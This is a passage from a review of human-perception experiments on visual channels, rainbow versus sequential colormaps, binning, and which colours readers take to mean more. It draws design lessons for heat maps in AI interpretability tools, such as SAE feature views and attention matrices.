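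The new exponent also changes the advice for the Golden Gate example. Suppose the circle on *Bridge* is full size and *Gate* should look 40% as strong. If area is proportional to activation, an exponent of 0.424 predicts that readers will judge *Gate* to be 68% as strong. The correction based on Stevens's exponent of 0.7 lowers this only to 57%. Making the radius proportional to activation gives 46%, which is the closest. This design exaggerates differences in area and looks like a mistake, but it may be the most accurate of the three if people really judge sides or diameters. These predictions are based on squares in a frame, though, so they may not hold for circles over words, which have no frame.

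For saturation, the new and older results differ even in the direction of the error. Stevens and Mertens and colleagues found exponents well above 1 for redness, which would mean that people underrate a half-saturated red. Lee's participants overrated it, at about 66%. The tasks differ, since Lee's participants placed a colour between two known ends instead of judging ratios, and the steps of the saturation scale were steps in screen values. But a designer who corrected a red scale using Stevens's exponent could easily make it worse.

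### How fair the comparison is to colour

The canvas gave the spatial channels an advantage. Participants could compare a line or square with the border while judging it, but they had to remember the colour scale from before the block. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this explains part of the gap between space and colour. A heat map with its colour key in view should be easier to read than these isolated colours.

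The coloured marks were lines, and Szafir found that colours are harder to distinguish on small marks than on large ones. Participants also used their own uncalibrated screens, which affect the difference between two greys more than a line's share of the canvas.

Each person gave only two estimates per channel, or 210 per channel in all. These are enough for a group average but too few to show much about individuals, and Stevens's exponents were least stable at the individual level.

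The saturation test used only red, on a scale from mid-grey to pure red. Those two colours are almost equally light, so people had little difference in lightness to go by. The white-to-red ramp of text heat maps gets darker as the colour becomes more intense, which gives readers two cues to the same value. People might therefore miss by less with this ramp than they did with saturation (15 points) or luminance (21 points), but the experiment did not test the combination.

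### Small differences along the scale

To measure just-noticeable differences, Lee and colleagues showed two marks side by side and asked whether they were the same. They added 45 participants for this task and left out position. They modelled the smallest detectable difference at a value x as

|Δ|(x) = w₀ · x/x_max + 1 / (1/(w_L · x) + 1/(w_R · (x_max − x))) + offset.

The first term is Weber's law. The second term is zero at both ends of the scale and positive in between, because an end can serve as a reference that makes nearby differences easier to see. The weights w_L and w_R let one end help more than the other, and the offset depends on how reliably people have to notice the difference.

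Only saturation followed Weber's law over its whole range, so the same difference gets steadily harder to see as the red gets stronger. The threshold for luminance was nearly constant through the darker part of the range, then dropped sharply close to white. The lines were drawn on a white canvas, so a small change near white may decide whether a line is visible at all. Area and length were the easiest to distinguish at low values, and people became more sensitive again as a mark approached the size of the canvas. Differences in tilt were clearest near horizontal and vertical. No channel was best at every value. Luminance, for example, ranked near the bottom at low values and first near its bright end.

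A text heat map on a white page shows weak scores in colours close to white, where differences in luminance are easiest to see. Pale highlights, which Szafir didn't test, may therefore be easier to tell apart than her formulas predict. Strong reds, at the other end of the ramp, are hard to tell apart by saturation and, as the white-to-red calculation showed, by lightness. Lee and colleagues recommend saturation for data that lie mostly at the low end. SAE feature activations are mostly low, and the ramp will help readers tell a weak activation from none. But it is a poor choice for ranking a feature's strongest examples, which is a common way to work out what the feature means.

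### When a second channel varies

Tools often show two quantities on the same mark, such as a circle whose size shows one number and whose shade shows another. Lee and colleagues had participants estimate one channel while a second varied at random, and compared their errors with those for the first channel alone.

Changes in luminance made saturation harder to judge, raising the typical miss from 15 to 22 points, but changes in saturation had almost no effect on judgments of luminance. A tool should therefore not show an activation as saturation and a second number, such as confidence, as lightness. If it has to use both, it should show the more important number as lightness. Length was the most robust channel. Its typical miss rose only from 11 to 12 points when luminance varied, which suggests that a tool can colour its bars without making them much harder to read.

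The largest effect was on tilt. When area also varied, the typical error for tilt rose from 9 points to 27, about what random answers would give. Varying tilt raised the error for area only from 19 to 22. Lee and colleagues count the warning against combining tilt and area among their most robust results. Part of the effect on tilt may come from their use of squares as the marks for area, since a square looks the same after a quarter turn. An arrow doesn't have this problem, so the result is weak evidence against vector fields that use arrows of different sizes.

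Each participant gave only one answer per pair of channels, so small effects could easily have gone unnoticed. Oddly, people judged luminance more accurately in every condition where something else also varied. Lee and colleagues have no confirmed explanation, but the estimates of luminance alone may have been unusually bad by chance. When length or tilt varied, the typical error was about 17 points. That would put luminance ahead of uncorrected area in the accuracy table, so its last place there is less certain.

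### Spotting an outlier

In the fourth task, participants saw 20 marks for a tenth of a second and said whether one was different. They knew in advance which channel to watch. If there was an outlier, it differed by half of the channel's range from the other marks, which were all identical. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Channel | Correct |
|---|---|
| Area | 92% |
| Hue | 90% |
| Position | 89% |
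| Curvature | 86% |
| Tilt | 83% |
| Length | 80% |
| Saturation | 79% |
| Luminance | 77% |

Area was the best channel for noticing a value, though among the worst for estimating one. Length was good for estimates but only moderate for noticing. A larger square also adds contrast because it covers more of the screen, and the data can't separate the effects of size and contrast. The step from 25% to 75% of the range also spanned more just-noticeable differences for area than for the other channels.

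These percentages are upper limits, because outliers are harder to find when the marks around them vary, and readers of a tool often don't know what they are looking for. An SAE feature comes fairly close to the experiment's conditions, because it is off on almost every token and a strong activation stands alone against a uniform background. Readers should find that token in a page of text more quickly if its size or hue is changed than if it is made darker. An attribution map, where nearly every word has some colour, is much further from what Lee and colleagues tested.

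### Printing the number

Interpretability tools usually make up for imprecise colours by showing the exact value when the reader points at a cell. *The Effect of Visual and Interactive Representations on Human Performance and Preference* (Han and Nacenta, 2020) compared this solution with four others. The 25 participants stood at an 84-inch touchscreen that showed a grid of 190 by 108 two-digit values. The values appeared as a plain table of digits, a red–blue heat map, the heat map with a tooltip where the pen pointed, the heat map with digits printed on it, or FatFonts, which are digits drawn with an amount of ink proportional to their value.

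Participants had to find a place with a given value, find the highest or lowest value, and outline a region above or below a threshold. Each of the first two columns gives the time and the share of exactly correct answers. The third gives the time and a score from 0 to 1 for how well the outline matched the true region.

| Display | Find a value | Find the extreme | Outline a region |
|---|---|---|---|
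| Colour | 6 s, 17% | 6 s, 44% | 14 s, 0.75 |
| Colour with tooltip | over 12 s, 69% | 21 s, 58% | 22 s, 0.77 |
| Colour with digits | 6 s, about 84% | 14 s, 76% | 28 s, 0.87 |
| FatFonts | 8 s, about 84% | 19 s, 67% | 31 s, 0.85 |
| Digits | over 12 s, about 84% | 28 s, 56% | 30 s, 0.87 |

Printing digits on the colours gave the best accuracy, or close to it, in all three tasks. It added no time to finding a value but roughly doubled the time for the other two tasks. People used the colours to find the right part of the field and the digits to decide between the candidates. They tended to get stuck on a local peak when they had only digits, and had to remember a shade while looking at another part of the screen when they had only colours.

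The tooltip was slower than printed digits in two tasks and less accurate in all three. For outlining a region, it was hardly more accurate than colour alone. People still preferred it to both plain colour and plain digits, so a tool's popularity is poor evidence that its tooltips work.

All three tasks involved searching or tracing. Han and Nacenta didn't test the case where a researcher already knows which token to check and only has to point at it. An earlier study they cite, by Manteau and colleagues, did include reading and comparing values, and there too tooltips were slower and less accurate than FatFonts. In an interpretability tool, the tooltip's main weakness is probably that it shows one number at a time, so a reader comparing values has to remember the others.

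The study also gives a better idea of how well people read colours with a key beside them. When participants looked for a value by colour alone, they missed by 4.7 units out of 100 on average, compared with 15 to 21 points for Lee's isolated marks. The two results can't be compared directly, because these participants searched for a colour to match a number and used a scale with two hues. Still, the gap is consistent with the idea that a visible key removes much of the error.

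Digits are practical only on some displays. The cells were 20 pixels wide, and a number that size fits under a word, so a text heat map could print one under each active token. An attention matrix for 1,000 tokens would be 20,000 pixels wide at that cell size, too wide for digits unless the reader zooms in. Two digits are also too few for a layer's raw activations, which differ greatly in size. Colours led people towards the right area because the simulated fields varied smoothly. Attention weights and feature activations can jump from one token to the next, so colour is a weaker guide to them.

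### How CLIP represents the same channels

In an earlier paper, *Assessing Graphical Perception of Image Embedding Models using Channel Effectiveness* (2024), Lee and his three co-authors tested some of these channels on CLIP, a model that turns an image into a fixed-length list of numbers (an embedding) that other models can use to describe or classify it. They varied length, tilt, area, luminance, saturation and curvature. Their proxy for accuracy was how closely the embeddings followed a straight line as the value increased, and their proxy for discriminability was the distance between successive embeddings.

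The three versions of CLIP did not rank the channels as people do. According to the project page, *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness*, saturation was the most linear channel, luminance and tilt were the least linear, and most channels had a linearity of only around 0.6. CLIP was most sensitive to changes in tilt around 45 degrees, whereas people are most sensitive near horizontal and vertical. The exception was that CLIP's embeddings were farther apart for short lengths, as Weber's law would predict for people.

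The 2024 paper took its human ranking from older work. The same researchers collected estimates in 2026, and the clearest disagreement with these is over tilt, which people judged about as well as position. Luminance is near the bottom for both.

Linearity is an indirect measure, because a model that uses the embedding could still recover a value from a curved path. But a developer who uses a vision model to check whether a heat map is readable shouldn't assume that the model has trouble with the same marks as people do.

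## Experiments on reading colour fields

Lee and colleagues tested colours on isolated marks, but in a heat map every colour touches others. Those neighbours change how a colour looks, and together the colours form ridges, edges and patches that may matter more to a reader than any single value. Most experiments on such fields come from cartography, medicine and climate science, where researchers have argued for decades about which colormap to use.

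### How neighbouring colours distort a reading

The eye has three types of cone cell, which respond mainly to long, medium and short wavelengths of light. According to the standard theory, the visual system recombines their signals into three opponent channels. The achromatic channel adds the long- and medium-wavelength signals and so carries luminance. The red–green channel takes the difference between those two signals, and the yellow–blue channel takes the difference between the achromatic channel and the short-wavelength signal.

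Simultaneous contrast happens in all three channels. It pushes the apparent colour of a patch away from the colours around it, so a grey patch looks darker on white than on black, and greener on red than on green. The effect is strongest where colours change smoothly, as they do in many heat maps.

Ware (1988), in *Color Sequences for Univariate Maps*, used this theory to predict which colormaps would work for two kinds of reading. The first is reading the value at one point using a colour key. On a grey scale that gets lighter as values rise, a medium value surrounded by high ones looks too dark because its neighbours are all lighter, so the reader picks too low a value from the key. A scale that imitates the spectrum should avoid this error because none of the three channels changes steadily in one direction along it. The neighbours are therefore less likely to all shift the point's appearance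 the same way, and a large shift in one channel should come with a small one in another.

The second kind of reading is seeing the form of the data, such as its ridges and valleys. The brain seems to get shape mainly from luminance, so Ware expected the opposite result here, with a grey scale showing form well and a spectrum showing it badly.

By the same reasoning, the white-to-red ramp of text heat maps should be poor for reading values. L* falls along the whole ramp while a* and b* rise, so neighbouring colours can shift all three towards the same end of the ramp. A moderately active word among very active ones should look paler than it is.

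### Testing the theory

In Ware's first experiment, ten observers saw a smooth peak with a small disc at its centre. The area around the disc had a colour from the extreme end of the scale, and the disc had one of the middle 12 colours in a 16-step key. Observers chose the key colour that looked most like the disc. They did this twice for each disc colour with each of five colour sequences: greys with equal steps of luminance, greys with equal steps of L*, grey to red, red to green, and a spectrum.

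The average error with the spectrum was less than a third of the error with any other sequence. With the greys, people's answers were consistently shifted away from the colour around the disc, as expected from contrast. But Ware had designed the display to produce strong contrast, so the spectrum's advantage should be smaller in ordinary use.

He therefore also tested a real map, of sea surface height in the North Atlantic. Twelve observers read values at 16 places, and were again more accurate with the spectrum than with the grey, grey–red and red–green sequences. They were also more accurate than with those three when they used a sixth sequence, which got steadily lighter while cycling through several hues. This sequence should have produced as much lightness contrast as the greys, so observers apparently ignored lightness and matched the hues. Surveying students were no more accurate than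 computer science students, which suggests that experience with maps doesn't remove the error.

The evidence on form was weaker. Ten observers looked at five simple surfaces and rated from 0 to 4 how well each colour sequence showed them. They rated the greys above the spectrum for a plain ramp and for ridges, which looked like flat coloured stripes in the spectrum. Ratings for the greys and the spectrum did not differ significantly for a bowl, a saddle and a sharp crease. The ratings were also opinions, since no observer had to find or identify a feature.

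Ware recommended combining the two ideas in a colour map whose lightness rises steadily while its hue varies. Viridis is a later example of this design, with a modest range of hues.

### The rainbow dispute

Rainbow colour maps, which resemble the spectrum, were the default in many programs for years. The best known is MATLAB's jet. Borland and Taylor made the standard case against them in "Rainbow Color Map (Still) Considered Harmful" (2007). They argued that these maps make smoothly changing data appear to have sharp boundaries, especially around yellow, and that viewers may mistake the boundaries for features. Kovesi's false anomalies at cyan, yellow and red are examples. Other critics add that the hues have no obvious order, so a reader without a key can't tell whether green means more than blue.

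Some experiments support the critics of rainbow colour maps. Borkin and colleagues (2011) compared a rainbow with a diverging map for finding disease in images of arteries, and found that diagnoses were significantly more accurate with the diverging map. Liu and Heer (2018) found that people read a rainbow map more slowly and less accurately than single-hue and other multi-hue maps.

Reda, Nalawade and Ansah-Koi (2018) ran the largest test that supports the rainbow colormap, in *Graphical Perception of Continuous Quantitative Maps*. They generated artificial terrain and varied its spatial frequency, which measures how much a picture varies within a given visual angle. Many small bumps have a higher spatial frequency than broad hills. Participants saw a colour key and clicked on a point they judged to have a given elevation, such as 750 feet on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The analysis covered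 87 people, each of whom used three of the nine colormaps at five spatial frequencies. The table shows typical errors at the middle frequency, calculated from the fitted model and given in percentage points of the data range.

| Colormap | Design | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | Fully saturated hues | 1.0 |
| Spectral | Diverging, many hues | 1.6 |
| Extended body heat | Steadily lighter, many hues | 2.1 |
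| Cubehelix | Steadily lighter, many hues | 2.3 |
| Cool-warm | Diverging, blue–white–red | 2.4 |
| Blue–yellow | Diverging, through grey | 3.2 |
| Body heat | Steadily lighter, few hues | 3.4 |
| Single hue | Steadily lighter, blue | 4.7 |
| Grey | Steadily lighter, no hue | 5.7 |

The error with the rainbow was about a fifth of the error with grey. The paper describes this advantage as about 2.3 orders of magnitude, but its logarithms have base 2. The rainbow was also about twice as accurate as the two maps that follow Ware's combined design, whereas Ware had found no significant difference between his own version and a spectrum. The comparisons among the rainbow, grey and cubehelix are the most reliable because the same participants used all three.

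Errors were about 1.8 times as large on the roughest terrain as on the smoothest, but the ranking stayed the same. Part of the increase may come from the difficulty of clicking on exactly the right pixel of a steep slope. The task was also easier than reading a heat map in one way, because people could click wherever the value occurred and avoid places where the surrounding colours were confusing. Someone reading a heat map usually wants the value at a particular place.

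In the table, the diverging cool-warm map had about half the error of the sequential single-hue map, even though elevation has no meaningful midpoint. The cartographer Cynthia Brewer and her colleagues had compared colour schemes in 1997, but they used choropleth maps, which give each region one flat colour, while Reda's terrain is closer to a heat map.

Two more experiments tested the perception of form. In one, 116 people judged which of two boxes contained steeper terrain. In the other, 158 people matched the profile of the terrain along a line to one of six drawings. With smooth terrain, no colour map was reliably better or worse than grey in either task. Differences appeared as the terrain got rougher. Under the fitted model, for the roughest terrain, people would pick the steeper box about 79% of the time with grey and about 90% with cool-warm, blue-yellow or the rainbow. They would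 choose the right profile about 80% of the time with grey, 82% with the rainbow, 88% with spectral and 91% with cool-warm.

These results contradict the second half of Ware's theory, because maps that get steadily lighter had no advantage in showing form. Reda and colleagues think that diverging maps did well because they use the range of lightness twice. This explanation also fits the 2017 study by Ware, Turton and colleagues, in which people could see faint ripples with such maps. Reda and colleagues suspect that Borkin's result has the same cause, since small abnormalities in an artery are fine detail.

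Even the roughest terrain Reda and colleagues used was fairly smooth for a screen image. Its median frequency was 11 cycles in 8 degrees, or about 1.4 cycles per degree. By Kovesi's figures, sensitivity to purely chromatic patterns starts to fall only above about 3 cycles per degree. An attention matrix whose 4-pixel cells alternate between high and low would have more than 6 cycles per degree at the viewing distance Reda and colleagues assumed. Lightness should matter much more at that frequency, so their success with hue may not carry over to such a matrix.

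### Colour names and what people notice

A rainbow colormap may also help because people can name its colours. Most people see a smooth ramp as a few categories, such as blue, green and yellow, and can attend to all the yellow areas in a picture at once. Reda and Szafir (2021) asked people to find the one plot in a line-up that came from a different statistical model. People did better with colormaps that crossed many colour names, and best with rainbows. A follow-up the same year found that easily named colours, such as a typical yellow, helped more than colours like beige.

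Both studies looked only for benefits. Reda, in *Rainbow Colormaps*, looked for costs as well, and proposed a measure of how strongly a colormap falls into categories:

1. Take 100 evenly spaced colours from the map.
2. Merge neighbouring colours into groups, using a statistical model of how people name colours, until the probability that two adjacent groups have different names exceeds 0.6 everywhere.
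3. Multiply the number of groups by the average ΔE between them.

In the first experiment, 68 people saw line-ups of six fields and clicked on the one that didn't belong. Two of the six were correct answers. One differed from the rest in where its large peaks and valleys lay (a global difference), and the other in the shape of some faint, bean-shaped ripples (a local difference). In earlier trials with viridis, Reda had adjusted the two differences so that people found them equally often when each appeared alone. The last column gives the share of correct answers that picked the global difference.

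| Colormap | Groups | Average ΔE | Score | Global answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet | 6 | 132 | 793 | 87% |
| Blue–orange | 6 | 83 | 500 | 78% |
| Viridis | 4 | 102 | 409 | 60% |
| Single-hue blue | 2 | 74 | 148 | 50% |

People also found one of the two differences more often with the colourful maps. But the more a map's colours fell into categories, the less often people reported the ripples, and this held for the perceptually uniform blue–orange map as well as jet. A boundary between two named colours seems to distract from small variations within each colour.

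These four maps also differ in lightness, so the second experiment used three versions of cubehelix with nearly the same rise in lightness but 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 turns through the hues. The share of global answers rose from about half to 69% and then 79%, which is strong evidence that the hues cause the shift. But because people could choose only one field, the experiments measured what they noticed first, so someone who knows to look for faint ripples may still find them in jet.

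One solution is to offer two colour maps. In the third experiment, each line-up had a single difference, either global or local, and 70 people could press a key to switch between single-hue blue and blue–orange. The half who often switched found the odd field 64% of the time, against 38% for the rest. This gap probably overstates the benefit of switching, because participants chose whether to switch, and the frequent switchers also spent longer on each line-up (23 seconds against 16). Even if the benefit is smaller, a switch may be worth including because it takes little work to add.

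### What climate scientists preferred

Almost all of these participants were students or paid online workers. *The Effect of Color Scales on Climate Scientists' Objective and Subjective Performance* (Dasgupta, Poco and colleagues, 2018) tested 39 climate scientists and analysed results from the 36 with normal colour vision, whose median experience in the field was ten years. The scientists compared pairs of world maps from climate models showing how much carbon plants take up. The maps used three colour scales: jet, a single-hue blue scale, and the Kindlmann scale, which gets steadily lighter from violet through blue, green and yellow to white. The researchers left out diverging scales because their collaborators felt that one would wrongly suggest a zero point in the data.

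In one task, the scientists learned the average value of the first map and estimated the average of the second. In another, they clicked on the region where they thought the two maps differed most. The error in the second task was the share of the largest difference that they missed, so a click on a region with 60% of the largest difference had an error of 40%.

| | Blue | Kindlmann | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|
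| Error in the average | 24% | 32% | 37% |
| Error in the region of greatest difference | 45% | 39% | 41% |
| Confidence about the average (1 to 5) | 3.04 | 3.26 | 3.26 |

The rainbow was clearly the worst for averages. When the two maps had similar spatial patterns, its error rose to 49%, compared with 29% for blue. Steady lightness can't be the only reason blue did better, because the Kindlmann colour map has a wider lightness range and did worse than blue. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that bands of hue hide changes within a band and exaggerate changes between bands.

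For the region of greatest difference, the ranking is much less certain. Blue was significantly worse than Kindlmann, but the overall test across the three colour maps was not significant (p = 0.10). One pair of maps gives an example of a false feature. When they saw the pair in the rainbow or in Kindlmann, nearly 20% of the scientists clicked on a part of South America that hardly differed between the two maps. Only one did so in blue. The values there happened to fall on the rainbow's red and Kindlmann's bright yellow.

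In a third task, the scientists rated how similar two spatial patterns were. Averaged over all pairs, the three colour maps did about equally well. Ratings made with the rainbow map followed the true similarity best when the patterns also differed in overall magnitude, and worst when they didn't.

The scientists' opinions did not match their results. About 94% were most familiar with the rainbow, roughly 70% thought they had been most accurate with it, and more than half preferred it. Even when they were confident about an average, their error with the rainbow was 37%, no lower than usual. Han and Nacenta found a similar mismatch with tooltips.

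### How far the task explains the disagreement

Much of the disagreement arises because the experiments used different tasks. Ware and Reda's first experiment asked people to match a colour to a key, which is easy when every value has its own recognisable hue. The climate scientists had to average a whole map. With a rainbow, a reader has to turn each hue back into a number first, because blue and yellow have no obvious average. With a single hue, the average of a pale area and a dark area is a medium shade.

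But it is easier to explain the results by task afterwards than to predict them from the task beforehand. Ware's theory correctly predicted which maps would be good for reading values, but it was only partly right about form in his own study and mostly wrong about it in Reda's. Reda's line-ups and the estimates of averages both involved the overall distribution of values, yet the rainbow was best in one and worst in the other. It may be much easier to notice that two distributions differ than to judge by how much.

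The studies also compared the rainbow map with different alternatives. It performed better than greys in 1988, but worse than a diverging map in the artery study and a single-hue blue map in the climate study. None of these results shows that rainbow maps are good or bad in general.

The case for using a rainbow colour map in interpretability tools is fairly weak. Its clearest strength is that it helps readers look up values, but a tool can print those exactly. It would still slow down readers comparing two tokens without the key, and many people with colour-vision deficiencies, whom these experiments excluded, have trouble telling its reds and greens apart. These problems matter most for image explanations, which often use rainbow overlays.

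### Continuous or binned colour

A rainbow colour map splits a continuous scale at points unrelated to the data. A designer can also split the scale deliberately by giving each range of values (a bin) one flat colour. Weather maps often do this, although it breaks the expressiveness principle, a common design rule that a display should show all the relationships in the data and no others.

Padilla, Quinan and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating the Impact of Binning 2D Scalar Fields*, tested whether breaking the rule does any harm. About 500 people, in five groups of roughly 100, did 12 tasks with a grey elevation map, such as finding the highest point or comparing and summarising regions. One group had a continuous scale, and the other four had bins of 10, 20, 30 or 40 metres on a scale from 75 to 510 metres, giving about 44 to 11 shades. With the finest bins, neighbouring shades were 2.3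 units of L* apart, close to one just-noticeable difference.

People with the continuous map finished many tasks faster, but they were never more accurate than people with the binned map, and were less accurate in some tasks. The expressiveness principle is therefore a poor guide to accuracy, at least for greys. Padilla and colleagues did not correct for simultaneous contrast, which affects greys strongly. Flat bins might help partly because a reader can match a whole area to the key instead of a single point on a gradient, but the overall result doesn't establish this.

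Binning would lose little resolution in a text heat map, because readers can distinguish only about 9 to 18 steps of the white-to-red ramp, according to Szafir's thresholds. The greater risk is that two nearly equal activations on either side of a bin edge can get different colours, while a larger difference within a bin disappears. SAE features have at least one natural bin edge, between zero and nonzero activation.

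### Measuring a colormap together with its data

Most measures of colormap quality are computed from the colormap alone. A common one, from Bujack and colleagues, is discriminative power. It is the map's speed (the change in perceived colour per unit of data) averaged over the scale. But most of a map's colour changes can fall in a range where a particular dataset has almost no values.

Duan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, propose a measure that takes the data into account. For a field f with one value at each point x, they calculate

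T(x) = s(f(x)) × ‖∇f(x)‖,

where s is the speed of the colormap at the value f(x), and ‖∇f(x)‖ is how steeply the data change at x. T is therefore the amount of colour change that a viewer gets for a small step across the picture. Its average over the picture is the data-aware discriminative power, and its variance shows how unevenly the colour changes are distributed. A third measure, roughness, captures how abruptly the perceptual response changes from one point to the next.

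The best map depends on the data, as a made-up example shows. Suppose map A covers 80 units of ΔE in the lower half of the scale and 20 in the upper half, while map B covers 40 in each. On a scale from 0 to 1, A has speeds of 160 and 40 ΔE per unit, and B has a constant speed of 80. Averaged over the scale, A's speed is 100 and B's is 80. But if a field is equally steep everywhere and has 90% of its area in the upper half of the scale, A's average over the field falls to 0.1 × 160 + 0.9 × 40 = 52 while B's stays at 80, so B shows more of this field.

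Duan and colleagues found such reversals when they compared eight real colormaps. On a plain ramp, where every value is equally common, the new rankings closely matched the old ones. But on artificial terrain whose values clustered in a narrow range, the spectral map dropped considerably from second place in discriminative power.

To validate the measure, they simulated two of Reda's experiments, without recruiting participants, and compared the scores with the published human results. For finding a value, the ranking of the maps broadly agreed with people's errors. They had expected discriminative power to be higher where errors were lower, but both rose with spatial frequency. Finer terrain is steeper, which raises T for every map. The measure can therefore help to choose between maps for one dataset, but its scores don't indicate which of two datasets is easier to read.

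For steepness judgements, they compared the average T in a steep box with the average in a flat box. The gap was similar for all colour maps on smooth terrain and larger for diverging and hue-rich maps on rough terrain, as in the human results. Part of this agreement follows from the formula, because T multiplies speed by steepness, so rougher terrain widens any difference between a fast map and a slow one.

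The measure also leaves out much of what the experiments found to matter. It doesn't model simultaneous contrast or colour names. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that it can't fully capture whether the colours have a clear order, because T records the size of a colour change but not its direction. A map's pattern of speeds can also differ markedly between the CIE's 1976 colour-difference formula and its 2000 revision.

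They also use T to adjust colormaps automatically, giving more of the colour path to ranges of values where the response is weak. This could help with neural activations, most of which fall within a tiny part of their range. However, if a tool adjusted the map separately for each text, readers could no longer compare texts by colour. The same problem occurs when a tool divides each sentence's values by that sentence's maximum.

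## Experiments on which colours people take to mean more

The designer of a heat map has to choose its colours and decide which end of the scale stands for high values. Karen Schloss, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and her colleagues call this decision the encoded mapping, and the reader's own expectation the inferred mapping. If the two differ, readers can read a colormap backwards even when its steps are perfectly uniform.

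The simplest way to find out which colours people take to mean more is to remove the colour key and ask them which areas show more. Cuff did this with temperature maps in 1973, and McGranaghan with maps of US states in shades of blue in 1989. In both studies people took darker colours to mean more. But most heat maps have a key, and people who answer the same question many times may try to keep their answers consistent.

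In *Mapping Color to Meaning in Colormap Data Visualizations*, Schloss, Gramazio and colleagues (2019) included a key and measured response time. The key determines the correct answer, and nearly everyone finds it, but people take longer when the key contradicts what they expect because they have to overcome a first impression. The researchers showed each picture both with a key where dark meant more and with one where light meant more, so the picture itself can't explain a difference in speed.

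### Darkness and opacity

Before this study, there were two main explanations for which colours people take to mean more. People might take darker colours to mean more on any background (a dark-is-more bias), or they might take the colours that contrast most with the background to mean more. McGranaghan's results fitted neither explanation well, because people took darker colours to mean more on white, grey and black backgrounds, but less consistently on black.

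Schloss and colleagues proposed an opaque-is-more bias as well. Some colour scales look like a layer of varying thickness over the background, and people may take the thicker parts to mean more. Chocolate powder on cream gets darker as it gets denser, while snow on asphalt gets lighter. A scale looks like this when its colours are mixtures of one strong colour and the background:

colour = s × strong colour + (1 − s) × background,

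where s runs from 0 to 1. To measure how far a scale departs from such a mixture, they drew a straight line in CIELAB from its most contrasting colour to the background. Their index is log(z + 1), where z is the root-mean-square distance of the scale's colours from that line. A low value means that the scale should appear to vary in opacity.

In the first experiment, 30 people looked at invented data about animal sightings on an alien planet, a subject nobody associates with particular colours. Each picture was a grid of 8 by 8 cells, with rows for species and columns for time of day. One half was mostly darker than the other, and participants pressed a key to say whether there were more sightings early (left) or late (right). The researchers varied which end of the colour scale was at the top of the legend and where the words "greater" and "fewer" stood, so people had to read the legend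 every time.

The main analysis covered four colour scales, on white and black backgrounds. With the red–yellow and black–red–yellow–white scales, people answered faster when dark meant more, and the advantage was equal on both backgrounds. ColorBrewer's blue scale gave the same result, but the advantage was smaller on black. With the grey scale, people were faster on white when dark meant more, but there was no reliable difference on black. The opacity index put the four scales in almost exactly this order, although four points are weak evidence for a correlation.

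In the second experiment, a more direct test, another 30 people saw scales that were straight mixtures of black and white, black and blue, or blue and white, each on black, blue and white backgrounds.

| Scale and background | Dark-is-more predicts | Opaque-is-more predicts | Faster when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fades into the background at its light end | Dark | Dark | Dark means more |
| Fades into the background at its dark end | Dark | Light | Light means more |
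| Doesn't fade into the background | Dark | Nothing | Dark means more |

The middle row matters most because the biases conflict there and opacity has the stronger effect. The bottom row has one exception, the blue–white scale on black, where darkness seemed to give no advantage. Schloss and colleagues suspect a carry-over from the other trials on black, where lighter colours did look more opaque, but they didn't test this.

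### Bright centres

The alien grids had little spatial structure, whereas an attribution map over a photograph often has a strong peak surrounded by weaker values. The neurologist G. D. Schott suggested in 2010 that people read the centre of such a pattern as the extreme, whatever its colour. In *The relation between color and spatial structure for interpreting colormap data visualizations* (2020), Sibrel, Rathore and colleagues tested this hotspot-is-more bias in four experiments with undergraduates. They again used alien sightings with a key and measured response times.

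| Experiment | People analysed | Centre was high in | Colour scales | Faster with a light centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50% of trials | Red–yellow, viridis | Dark means more |
| 2 | 30 | 77% | Red–yellow, viridis | No difference |
| 3 | 30 | 77% | Black–red–yellow–white, viridis | No significant difference |
| 4 | 30 | 77%, with less noise | Black–red–yellow–white, viridis | Light means more, except with viridis |

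With a dark centre, people were faster in every experiment when darker colours meant more. The light-centre results in the table are more informative because the two biases conflict there.

In the first experiment the centre's position made no difference. Sibrel and colleagues thought people might have learned to ignore it, since the key made the centre the low point in half the trials. In the other experiments the centre was always high for 14 of the 20 datasets, which made it a better clue. The table's last column comes from the other six, for which all versions of the key appeared equally often. The two biases now roughly cancelled out, but with strong lightness contrast and little noise, the bias towards reading the centre as high outweighed the bias towards reading darker colours as more.

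It is unclear how much the lower noise contributed. In a separate task, people only had to point out the side with the hotspot, and they were no faster in experiment 4 than in experiment 3. The training matters more for applying the result. All 20 practice trials in experiments 2 to 4 had a high centre, so participants had reason to expect one before they started. People may have learned to distrust the centre in the first experiment and to trust it in the later ones, but someone opening an attribution map for the first time has had no such training.

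In each of experiments 2 to 4, among pictures whose centre was always high, people were about 100 milliseconds faster when the centre was dark than when it was light.

### Dark backgrounds without a key

According to the 2019 account, the background matters only if the colours appear to vary in opacity. Zimnicki, Tseng and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of data distribution and granularity on color semantics*, looked for an exception in maps with a large black area on a black page. The area might look like a hole, and people might then take light colours to mean more even if the scale doesn't look translucent.

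Researchers removed the key and asked 1,723 online participants which side of a map had larger numbers. Each person saw one of ten colour scales on a white or black page, with the data drawn as a coarse grid or a smooth field. In some versions the light and dark areas were balanced, and in others most of the map was dark.

With scales that mostly ran from black to white, people chose the dark side less often when the map was mostly dark. Contrary to the hole hypothesis, this effect was about the same on white pages as on black. With ColorBrewer's blue and red scales, people consistently took darker colours to mean more in every condition.

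The results for viridis and plasma were surprising. When the map was smooth and mostly dark, people chose the dark side on a white page and the light side on a black one, even though both scales have coloured ends and shouldn't look translucent on either background. The researchers have no explanation. The result needs repeating, but it means that a low risk of apparent opacity no longer guarantees that people will read a scale the same way on both backgrounds.

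This could matter for interpretability because software normally shows high values in viridis's yellow end, so a field of mostly small activations is mostly dark purple, like the maps in this condition. Without a key, readers who see the field on a white page may take the purple areas to be the active ones. A black page may not help if the display is made of cells, as an attention matrix is, because people who saw mostly dark grids in these colours took the dark side to mean more on both white and black pages.

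What a map shows can also affect which colours people take to mean more. Schoenlein, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Effects of Direct and Relational Associations for Visual Communication*, asked people about maps of sunshine, shade, wildfire, ocean water and glacial ice, also without a key. Both the dark-is-more bias and the colours people associated with each subject influenced their answers. If people strongly associate light yellow with sunshine, they can take it to mean more sunshine. An activation has no colour of its own, but people might associate a colour with the subject of an SAE feature, such as snow.

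### What a mismatch costs

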